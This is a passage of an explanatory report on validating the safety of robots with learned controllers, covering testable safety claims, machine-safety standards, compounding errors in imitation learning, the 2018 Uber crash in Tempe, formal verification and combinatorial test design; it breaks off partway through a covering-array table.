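# Validating the safety of machine-learned robots: what passed tests show and what they leave open

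## What a safety claim about a learned robot says

A machine-learned robot is a robot whose movements come at least partly from a model that engineers trained on data, rather than from rules they wrote. This model, called the learned controller or policy, turns sensor readings into actions. Robot arms, wheeled warehouse carriers, driverless cars and humanoids can all use one. Validating such a robot means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for a particular use. Most of that evidence comes from trials, in which people run the robot, or a simulation of it, many times and count what goes wrong. But a robot can pass a very large number of trials and still hurt someone under a combination of conditions that no trial included, such as poor light, a wet floor and a person kneeling where people normally stand.

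Until recently, operators could address much of this worry by fencing robots off from people. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, had to keep earlier versions of its Digit humanoid behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled the Digit 5, which it designed to work close to people without barriers (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). An Agility executive gave the commercial reason, which is that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls. The logistics firm GXO is taking Digit into two more US warehouses (Peachey, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, 2026). It also plans to bring in up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

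Humanoid makers know of no one killed or seriously hurt by their robots, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, though a humanoid did kick a small child during a performance in China, and some models now approach 200 pounds. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. But its earlier Digit robots worked behind barriers, so people must have been out of reach for nearly all of those hours, and the record is little evidence of how a Digit behaves with someone standing next to it.

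### Learned and programmed controllers

Engineers who program a palletising arm write down what it should do in each case, and a colleague can check the code against the requirement. A learned controller is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations or through scored practice in simulation. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until the results are good, so nobody writes code for its behaviour that a colleague could check. NVIDIA, which supplies chips and simulation software for this work, describes how Agility trained whole-body controllers for Digit in simulation and then used them in real warehouses and factories.

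Engineers cannot tell by reading a trained network's parameters what it will return for an input they have never tried. People in the industry often call such machines "probabilistic" rather than "deterministic", which is slightly misleading because a trained network can return exactly the same output every time it receives the same input.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples instead of a written requirement. That specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety in those gaps depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known examples should produce a response between the two known responses. Some learning methods do not reliably meet this assumption. A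 component can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Similarly, if everybody in a warehouse robot's training images wore a reflective vest, the controller may in effect have learned to avoid vests.

Safety engineering distinguishes verification from validation, and machine learning makes verification harder. The National Academies define verification as checking that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation as checking that the system is fit for its intended safety purpose. Verification needs a requirement to check against, but it is hard to write down, in terms of pixels, the requirement that an image contains a person. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) raised this problem for driverless cars. It named learning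 from examples as one of five areas that challenge the usual development process for car software, which ties each type of test to a design or requirements document. Mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour exist, but they cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing too, and the safety argument depends far more on trials than it would for a programmed machine.

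### The loop

A robot's outputs change its later inputs, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next photograph. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned components, describes a cycle in which sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, motors carry it out, and the action changes both the surroundings and what the sensors pick up next.

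When a robot reaches for a box, its own arm may block the camera's view of the box. The box, or a person near it, may have moved between the measurement and the motion. If the gripper nudges the box to an angle that appeared in no demonstration, the robot has to make its next decision from there, and a small error can lead to a larger one. Replaying recorded sensor data is therefore a limited test, because the recorded images don't change in response to the robot's actions as they would in a warehouse.

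### Where the robot works, and how often it meets what

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the robot is meant to work, including the places, weather, people, objects and speeds. A driving system's domain might be freeways in daylight and good weather. A warehouse robot's domain might be indoor aisles with a minimum width and lighting level, adults on foot, and boxes under a maximum weight. A safety claim applies only within the domain, and it depends on a person or device keeping the robot there.

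The domain lists the conditions that can occur, and the operational profile adds how often each condition, and each combination of conditions, occurs in real use. Two warehouses can share a domain but have very different profiles. For example, staff might enter the robots' aisles twice a shift in one warehouse, while in the other pickers work there all day and kneel to reach the bottom shelves. The robot's overall rate of dangerous behaviour is the average of its rates in each condition, weighted by the time it spends in that condition. The same controller can therefore be acceptable in the first warehouse and unacceptable in the second.

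Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to this. The National Academies point out that training tends to reduce average error by allowing more mistakes on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common. In their example, developers train a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and the unchanged system then performs worse at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

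### Finishing the task and doing no harm

In this report, a dangerous failure is behaviour that could injure someone, whether or not the robot completes its task. Developers mostly report task success, which is a poor measure of safety.

Suppose a robot puts a heavy box on the right shelf on time, but swings it within a few centimetres of a kneeling worker's head on the way. The log records a success. If another robot fails to grip the box, stops and waits for help, the log records a failure, although nobody was at risk. A developer might therefore raise the success rate by removing thousands of harmless failures without making near misses any less frequent. Some changes could even make them more frequent, for instance if the robot saves time by cutting corners on its route. In their account of how to assess a robot, Gao and colleagues distinguish robustness, the ability to maintain task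 performance under disturbance, from safety, which means keeping risks within stated limits. They also note that reducing human interventions may cut costs but can make a robot less safe if it doesn't get help it needs.

Testers therefore have to record danger separately in every trial. They also need a working definition of "could injure", such as a minimum distance from a person at a given speed or a maximum contact force. Otherwise a near miss counts only if an observer happens to notice it. If no person or dummy was near the robot during the trials, a record without dangerous failures may show only that there was nobody to endanger. Stopping a robot doesn't always make it harmless either, since a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on the person beside it.

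### Turning "the robot is safe" into something testable

Suppose a company has built a warehouse robot with a learned controller and run 1,000,000 one-minute trials. In each trial, the robot did one task, moving a box from a cart to a shelf. The company saw no dangerous failures. It now plans a fleet of 10,000 robots, each doing 200 such tasks a day, and its managers want to announce that the robot is safe.

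No trial result could contradict that announcement as it stands. If a robot bruised someone's hand next week, the managers could reply that they had meant serious injuries, that the aisle was unusually dark, or that no machine is perfect. To rule out such replies, they have to settle four things in advance.

Anyone making a safety claim about a learned robot has to say which harm they mean. In the example, harm means any behaviour that could injure a person. Crushed boxes and missed deliveries do not count, however much they cost.

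The company has to state its safety claim as a rate, because no finite number of trials can show that a dangerous failure never happens. It sets a target of at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The trials are counted in tasks and the target in hours, while the people who work in these buildings will care about how many dangerous events the whole fleet produces in a year. The same rate may look tiny in one of these units but not in another.

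A safety claim has to state both the operating domain (the conditions the robot is meant to work in) and the operational profile (how often it meets each of them). Otherwise a company could meet its safety target by running every trial in a bright, dry, empty hall.

Finally, they have to state how confidently the evidence rules out luck, because a robot with a mediocre failure rate can pass a short run of trials by chance. The example uses 95 per cent confidence, a common convention. This means that if the true failure rate were worse than the target, trials as extensive as these would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of turning out this well. It does not mean that the robot is 95 per cent safe, or that 95 per cent of the robots are safe.

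With all four in place, the announcement becomes something like this:

> Within the stated operating domain, and when conditions occur as often as the operational profile specifies, robot behaviour that could injure a person occurs at most once per million hours of operation. The evidence supports this claim at 95 per cent confidence.

Somebody could now show that claim to be false. Whether a million clean trials are enough to support it depends on statistics and on how closely the trials resembled real use. Companies have begun to describe safety in measurable terms. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics promises "quantifiable AI safety performance", which is to include measuring its models' failures and watching deployed robots for conditions that its developers did not anticipate. An outsider can check a promise like that once it comes with a rate, a domain and a level of confidence.

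### How demanding is one failure per million hours?

The company's target has a basis in ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. The standard grades these parts on five Performance Levels, from a (the least demanding) to e, and each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the band for level d as one in ten million per hour up to, but not including, one in a million per hour. The company's target is the upper limit of that band, so a robot would have to do slightly better than the target to fall within level d.

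This is a sensible region to aim for. Designers determine the required level by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are often in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. For a paper-cutting guillotine, whose operator has to reach under the blade, IFA determines that level e is required. A robot that could also injure people seriously, but moves slowly enough for them to step aside, would require one level lower.

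The comparison ends there, though, because Performance Levels apply to safety functions, which are specific protective reactions, such as interrupting the cut when a hand breaks the light beam in front of the blade. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that designers have to state each function's trigger, the required reaction and the time allowed. An instruction such as "Put the box on the shelf without hurting anybody" has no single trigger or correct reaction. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the standard, covers only the safety-related part of the control system, and DGUV adds that the standard's chapter on software contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

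Learned robots can also fail in a different way. The hourly figure for a safety function depends largely on how reliable the components are, how the designers arranged them and how well self-tests catch faults such as a stuck relay or a dead sensor. A learned controller can injure someone while every component works as intended, for example because its training data included no one kneeling. Every robot that runs the same trained model then has the same flaw.

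One robot can have both kinds of control. Digit has a separate safety controller whose functions meet level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That rating is evidence about whether a protective function will work when triggered. Agility has to establish by other means how often the learned controller will create a situation where someone needs that protection, and whether every such situation will trigger the function.

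## Why the parts do not predict the behaviour of the whole

Engineers usually establish that a machine is safe by finding out what each component does and working out what the components will do together. They use trials mainly to confirm the answer. If the company with the warehouse robot could do the same, it would rely much less on its million trials to show that the robot is safe.

### The V-model

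The usual form of this reasoning is the V-model, a development process that engineers draw as a letter V. On the way down, they divide a requirement for the whole machine into requirements for subsystems and then for single components. At the bottom, they build the components. On the way up, they test each component against its own requirement, assemble the components, and test the finished machine against the original requirement.

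An ordinary programmed carrier, for example, might drive along a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres per second and have to stop at least half a metre from a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, and they engage at most 0.2 seconds after the laser scanner detects the person. The carrier travels up to 0.3 metres during that delay, then needs one more second and another 0.75 metres to stop. The person covers 1.92 metres in the same 1.2 seconds. Together they cover 2.97 metres, so with the half-metre margin the scanner has to detect a person at 3.47 metres or more. The engineers write 3.5 metres into the scanner's specification, and its supplier can test that figure on a bench without the carrier.

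Arguing from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole machine works if every component meets its specification and the specifications together imply the requirement for the whole machine. The argument can fail even without machine learning. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions a NASA study of conventional software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. Several parts of the program ran at once and could interfere with one another's sensor readings, and the investigators concluded that the software was "untestable". Learned components make both conditions harder to meet.

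### A component without a specification

Suppose the company replaces the laser scanner with cameras and a trained network that finds people. The carrier still needs to detect a person at 3.5 metres. For the scanner, engineers could express this requirement in physical terms, such as detecting a surface of a certain size that reflects a certain share of the light. For the network they have only the training images, which is the gap in the development process that Koopman and Wagner pointed to. If the images include no kneeling workers, the network may fail to detect them, even though no written requirement excludes them.

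The National Academies propose keeping the V-model but changing its contents. For each scenario and each learned component, designers would specify how much training data to collect and how it must vary. They would train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and extrapolate to estimate how much data they need to reach their target accuracy. A separate team would specify and collect its own test data, and would alter image backgrounds to catch components that rely on the wrong cue.

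This is better than using an unplanned set of images, but it produces an error rate on a sample, and error rates don't combine the way specifications do. Suppose the camera network and a second learned detector, which uses the laser scanner's data, each miss one kneeling person in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If they miss exactly the same people, perhaps those half behind a shelf, the pair still misses one in 100. The separate test results are consistent with either figure, so somebody has to test the two detectors together.

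The tolerable error rate also depends on the rest of the design. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of data, the errors that remain, and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the system. Engineers therefore can't decide how accurate a person detector must be until they know how other components will handle its errors.

Rueß and Burton argue that learned, autonomous systems undermine the assumptions of traditional safety engineering: that a responsible person can take over, that the machine's behaviour is predictable enough to test, and that engineers know its surroundings in advance. Established standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software, also expect a complete specification before operation begins. The warehouse company could partly restore these conditions by restricting its robot to a few well-lit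 aisles, which would strengthen its safety argument but make the robot less useful.

### How small errors grow in a closed loop

Even a very accurate component can behave poorly once its outputs affect its inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows this mathematically for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. In a closed loop, the network's own actions can lead it to inputs unlike those it met in training, although developers typically assume that the inputs will be similar.

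Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Each step adds at most one unit of loss. If a mistake affected only its own step, the total loss would be about εT. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, up to the order of εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because it has to get the previous t − 1 steps right. If it never gets back on track, it loses that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives:

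> expected loss = sum over t from 1 to T of ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1), which is at most the smaller of T and εT²

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses ten actions a second, so that a one-minute trial has 600 steps, and its policy departs from the expert once in 10,000 steps. Counting each step separately gives an average of 0.06 wrong actions per trial. But nearly 6 per cent of trials will contain a mistake, on average about halfway through. If the robot never recovers, the expected loss is about 17.7 steps per trial, nearly 300 times as much. A two-minute task takes twice as long, but its expected loss is almost four times as large, at about 69 steps. Agreement of 99.99 per cent with recorded demonstrations does not rule out these losses.

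The result is a worst case, not a forecast. It assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound cannot be improved for plain copying, but in their example a learner needs only one demonstration to perform perfectly. The calculation above also assumes that the robot never recovers, whereas a real gripper that misses a box can often try again. The loss is in task performance, so a robot that has wandered off course may be useless without endangering anyone.

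Robot arms and legs take continuous commands, such as joint angles, which a learner almost never reproduces exactly. It therefore makes little sense to count actions as right or wrong. Whether a small deviation shrinks or grows depends on the robot's mechanics and control.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on the learner's own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train the learner over several episodes of interaction, so it gets examples from states that its own actions led to. This helps when the expert could recover from those states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case an expert who answers questions is no better than a fixed set of demonstrations, because advice cannot help after a mistake that is beyond repair.

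Controllers that learn through scored practice in simulation, like Digit's, encounter the consequences of their own errors during training, so the argument applies less directly to them. The National Academies warn that such controllers can still become unstable and crash. For both kinds of controller, accuracy on recorded data cannot replace trials in which the policy controls the robot.

### The Tempe crash

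Harm can also come from how one component handles another's output. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip.

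The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how abruptly it could start braking. Simple arithmetic suggests that, within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, so it had enough time and road. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

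| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
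| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

All of these labels were wrong, but this alone need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid hitting vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects too. The critical failure occurred in the next stage, where the software predicted each object's path from its typical goal and its tracking history, or past positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the woman as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving.

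When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, which is to travel along the lane. Its prediction therefore kept switching between her staying where she was and her travelling up the road beside the car, when she was walking across the road. The software could have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

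The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in emergencies the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the braking the system permitted could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

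The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched this off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at a constant speed, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

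That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the remaining one, although it had the cameras to do so.

The accident could partly be described as an ordinary component failure, because the classifier misidentified the woman every time. A careful reviewer might also have noticed that the system made no provision for jaywalkers. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated, so the accident was hardly unforeseeable.

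Testing each component alone would have given a poor idea of the danger. A label that keeps changing does little harm if the next component keeps the object's history. A one-second delay matters much less if the software recognises the hazard five seconds ahead. Uber had reasons for the delay and for switching off Volvo's braking, and a reviewer who assumed that the other protections would work might have found either decision tolerable.

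The test record gave little warning either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode across its test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had run into the Uber car. None of the 37 involved an Uber car striking a pedestrian.

Uber also had to change several components to fix the system. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changes, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That is the company's own result on a case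 its engineers already knew, and it doesn't show which changes made the difference.

### Safety as a property of the system

The Tempe crash fits a long-standing argument by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, that safety is an emergent property of a whole system and arises from the way its parts interact. In her view, even a component that is reliable by itself cannot be safe by itself. An engineer can measure how often a valve opens when it should, but whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe and who is standing at the other end. Leveson treats an accident as a failure by the people and devices controlling a system to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even when nothing has broken.

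She developed this idea into a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system as a set of control loops, with commands going one way and feedback returning. The drawing includes human operators and managers as well as software. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or apply it for too short or too long a time. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these dangerous cases, including a controller's incorrect model of what it controls.

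An analyst applying the method to the Tempe car could find two problems in the design documents without assuming that any sensor breaks. The braking command could come too late because the software misjudged where the pedestrian was going. The operator was supposed to take over during the one-second delay but had no signal that it had begun.

The method can also cover a whole fleet. If a hundred warehouse robots each stop correctly when they lose their network connection, they may block every aisle, including the one to the fire exit. Something similar happened on public roads when a power cut led many Waymo cars to request remote help at once, creating a backlog.

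STPA provides limited evidence of safety. It depends on the analysts thinking of the right scenarios, and it gives no probabilities, so it can't establish, for example, that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. It is also less informative for a learned controller, because the analysts can identify a dangerous command but can't read through the network to find out what would make it issue one. They can still give the testers a list of situations to try.

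### Policies without internal interfaces

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's system had separate stages and recorded what passed between them. Rueß and Burton describe the usual arrangement of stages as a loop of sensing, planning and acting, in which developers often use machine learning for the sensing and more traditional software for the planning. The National Academies present a driverless-car architecture with eight separate vision components in its perception stage alone. Testers can measure each component's error rate on its own test set.

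An end-to-end policy replaces these stages with one trained network. Rueß and Burton cite an early case, an experimental NVIDIA car whose network turned sensor readings directly into driving commands. Many newer robots use vision-language-action policies, in which a network receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" and returns the next few movements. Such a network need not contain any quantity that means "person, 3.5 metres ahead". Without one, engineers have nowhere to apply the carrier's 3.5-metre specification and no log of classifications to read after an accident.

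Developers can train the network to report what it detects as an extra output. This helps with diagnosis, but the robot's movements may not depend on the report, so the robot could keep driving even when the network correctly reports a person.

An end-to-end policy may still be safer than a modular one. Uber's software lost the pedestrian's history at an interface that its engineers had designed, and an end-to-end policy need not have such an interface. Training the whole network at once can also teach it which perceptual mistakes matter for the robot's movement. But the company would have to establish that the policy is safer through trials of the whole robot, because it could no longer base the argument on tests of the parts.

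### Proving things about a network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so it can have properties that engineers can prove without relying on sampled inputs. If a proof covers every input in some range, it doesn't matter which of those inputs the testers tried.

Suppose a network has two internal units and one input, x, which can take any value from 0 to 3. One unit returns x − 1 and the other returns 2 − x, except that each returns zero when its result would be negative. The network's output is the sum of the two, which sets a robot's speed in metres per second. The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 3.

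The engineers can start by working out the range of each unit. Both lie between 0 and 2, so the output must lie between 0 and 4. This range is too wide to prove that the speed never exceeds 3, because it treats both units as if they could reach 2 at once. The engineers then split the input range in half. For x between 0 and 1.5, the first unit lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0.5 and 2, so the output is at most 2.5. The other half gives the same limit, so the speed never exceeds 3 for any of the infinitely many inputs. Practical verification tools compute the ranges in better ways, but many of them also bound the output, split the problem and bound the output again.

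Splitting requires far more computation as networks grow. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a related method to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 small networks. Each received five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Each network had 300 internal units that could be active or inactive, which makes 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The solver ruled out most of them in bulk.

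It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated numerical ranges. It also found an input that random testing could easily have missed, for which another network violated its requirement. It ran out of time on one of the properties.

By a simple count, each of those networks has about 13,000 adjustable parameters, whereas vision-language-action policies often have billions. Newer tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that no small change to the pixels of one particular image will alter the label. For many images, even this cannot be proved, because a small change does alter the label. The National Academies noted in 2025 that accuracy had not risen much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a standard benchmark that tests image classifiers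 with deliberate small changes.

### From one decision to the whole journey

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice. They don't establish that an aircraft which keeps following the advice will avoid a collision. To check that, engineers also have to model the aircraft's motion, using closed-loop reachability analysis.

Reachability analysis begins with every state in which the task might start, such as all positions and speeds within a given range. It computes every command the network could give in those states, then uses a model of the robot's motion to find every state the robot could be in a tenth of a second later. It repeats these steps until the task ends. If none of the states it finds involves a collision, the robot cannot collide, provided the model is right.

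Each calculation has to overestimate the set of possible states, because a set that left one out could not prove the robot safe. These overestimates compound, so widening the set by just 1 per cent at each of the 600 steps in a one-minute trial would make the final set about 390 times too wide. It would then probably include a collision, even if the real robot could not have one.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the long calculation by finding a set of safe states that the robot never leaves. Rueß and Burton describe safe emergency braking in this form. A car that brakes from any state in the set must end up in the set again. Engineers then need to check only one step to cover a journey of any length. It is hard to find a set that has this property and is large enough to be useful.

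### Contracts for a camera

These methods work on quantities such as distance and speed, while a modern robot starts from camera images. An assume-guarantee contract can connect the two. Each component has a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions, and engineers check that those assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees or from the stated operating domain. The V-model makes the same argument, but here a computer can check it.

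The company can't prove much about the warehouse carrier's camera network, for example, so it writes a contract for the network. Whenever a person is in the aisle within five metres and the light is above a stated minimum, the network must report the person's distance to within 0.3 metres. The controller brakes as soon as the reported distance falls to 3.8 metres. If the contract holds, the true distance is then at least 3.5 metres. The carrier and the person close 2.97 metres of that distance before the carrier stops, so at least 0.53 metres remain. This result holds for any camera network that meets the contract, so the company could replace the network without redoing the calculation.

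But the company still has to show that the network meets this requirement. A proof would have to cover every image that contains a person within five metres, and nobody has a mathematical definition of those images. The National Academies make the same point about specifying that an image contains a car. More computing power would not supply the definition. A precise rule for deciding which images contain a person would itself be a perfect person detector, and if engineers had one, they wouldn't need to train a network.

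Researchers have tried to get around this by replacing real images with a computer model that generates images from the positions of the camera, the person and the lamps. A proof can then cover every image the model generates, but not a reflection or a crouching posture that the model leaves out.

The other option is to measure how often the network meets its contract. Suppose it does so in 99.9 per cent of the test images that contain a person. The stopping calculation is still valid, but it now applies only when the network is right. If the network misses a person, the company can't assume that it will detect them in the next image a tenth of a second later, because a person in dark clothes behind a cart looks much the same in both. So the company must again rely on a statistical estimate from trials for the part of the argument that matters most to people's safety.

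Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging what robot policies do. They find that rule-based and formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where the written criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion represent the task accurately. The formal methods include proofs that a robot will stay within safe states, and checks on whether a planned movement could reach an obstacle, which require the obstacle's location. Engineers can use such checks in safety filters that block a policy's dangerous commands, but this does not prove that the policy itself is safe.

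The model of the surroundings can be wrong even when the cameras work perfectly. If the floor is wet and the carrier's brakes are only half as effective, it needs two seconds and 1.5 metres to stop after the initial delay. By then the person would have walked 3.52 metres. Including the 0.3 metres the carrier travels during the delay, they would need 5.32 metres between them. The controller starts braking with as little as 3.5 metres left, so the carrier would still be moving when it reached the person. The original proof remains correct, but it assumed a dry floor and so does not cover this case.

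Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash of a car in an automated mode, which they attribute to the combination of a white truck against a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Engineers could add any of these conditions to a model once they had thought of it, but the combinations quickly become too numerous to list.

For the warehouse company, the proof is most useful as a list of conditions to check. It depends on the friction of the floor, the walking speed of the staff, the minimum light, and people coming into view at least five metres away. The company can measure each of these in the building. The proof doesn't cover a worker kneeling behind a cart in poor light on a wet floor, because that case violates several of its assumptions at once. The company can only find out what the robot does then by testing it.

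## Choosing test conditions when the combinations cannot all be tried

Somebody at the warehouse company thought of the worker kneeling in poor light on a wet floor. Testers can't set up every combination of conditions, so they need a systematic way to choose which ones to test if they are to find the dangerous combinations that nobody thought of.

### Factors and levels

Testers begin by listing the factors, which are the things that can vary between trials and might affect the robot. For the warehouse robot these include the lighting, the floor, the size and surface of the box, the position of the camera, and how many people are nearby and what they are doing. If the robot takes instructions in ordinary language, their wording is a factor too. Testers then choose a few levels for each factor. The floor, for example, might be dry, dusty, wet, oily or littered with plastic film. Brightness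 varies continuously, so testers divide it into ranges and try a value from each.

Testers can draw the list of conditions from the operating domain, from a hazard analysis such as STPA, and from the assumptions behind any proof. For robots that follow instructions, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist. It classifies each change by whether it affects the camera image, the instruction, or the movements a competent operator would have to make. A change can have one or more of these effects, which gives seven categories, and the taxonomy lists 22 types of change across them.

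The checklist helps testers find factors that people overlook. A heavier box or a more slippery surface may look the same to the camera but require a different movement. The taxonomy is compared with 15 earlier datasets, benchmarks and policies, of which only two varied a hidden property of an object, such as its weight. The comparison has no column for hidden properties of the surroundings, such as friction. But none of the taxonomy's 22 types is a person near the robot. The taxonomy is about whether a robot can still do its task, so a tester concerned with injuries has to add people to the list.

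### Counting the combinations

Suppose the company's list has 20 factors with five levels each. That makes 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. One robot trying a new combination every minute would need about 180 million years to try them all. A million distinct trials would cover about one combination in a hundred million. Some combinations are impossible, such as a person kneeling in an empty aisle, but removing them would still leave far too many to test.

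This fraction makes testing look more hopeless than it is. If the robot goes wrong whenever the light is dim, the floor is wet and a person is kneeling, the other 17 factors don't matter, and any trial with those three conditions could expose the fault. It therefore makes sense to count the combinations of a few factors at a time. There are 190 ways to choose two factors out of 20, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of levels, which makes 4,750 pairs in all. The same calculation for three and six factors gives:

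| Factors combined | Combinations of levels | Combinations in each trial | Trials that are enough to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 190 | 208 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,140 | 1,478 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 38,760 | about 316,000 |

The last column comes from an averaging argument. A trial with randomly chosen levels has a 1 in 25 chance of including any particular pair of levels. On average it therefore includes 1/25 of the pairs still missing, so at least one possible trial includes at least that many. If the testers always pick such a trial, at most 4,750 × (24/25)^N pairs are missing after N trials. This limit drops below one at the 208th trial, so no pair is missing by then.

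Fewer than a million trials could cover even the 606 million six-way combinations if the company chose the conditions deliberately. On a physical robot, the trials alone would take about 220 days at one minute each, and somebody would have to wet the floor and move the lamps between them. Testing six-way combinations therefore probably requires a simulator, though pairs and triples are manageable in a real building.

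The company can't assume that its existing million trials did this. If it let conditions arise as they do on a normal working day, rare ones seldom coincided. Suppose dim light, a wet floor and a kneeling person each occur in 1 per cent of tasks, independently of one another. All three then coincide once in a million tasks on average, and a million trials have a 37 per cent chance of never including the combination. The planned fleet, doing two million tasks a day, would encounter it about twice a day. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic here as well, because people kneel to wipe up spills.

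### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of tests that contains every combination of levels for any two factors, or any three, or whatever number the tester chooses. That number is the array's strength. This array of strength two has four factors with three levels each:

| Test | Light | Floor | Person | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Dry | Absent | Plain |
| 2 | Bright | Dusty | Standing | Dark |
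| 3 | Bright | Wet | Kneeling | Shiny |
| 4 | Dim | Dry | Standing | Shiny |
| 5 | Dim | Dusty | Kneeling | Plain |
| 6 | Dim | Wet | Absent | Dark |
| 7 | Glare | Dry | Kneeling | Dark |
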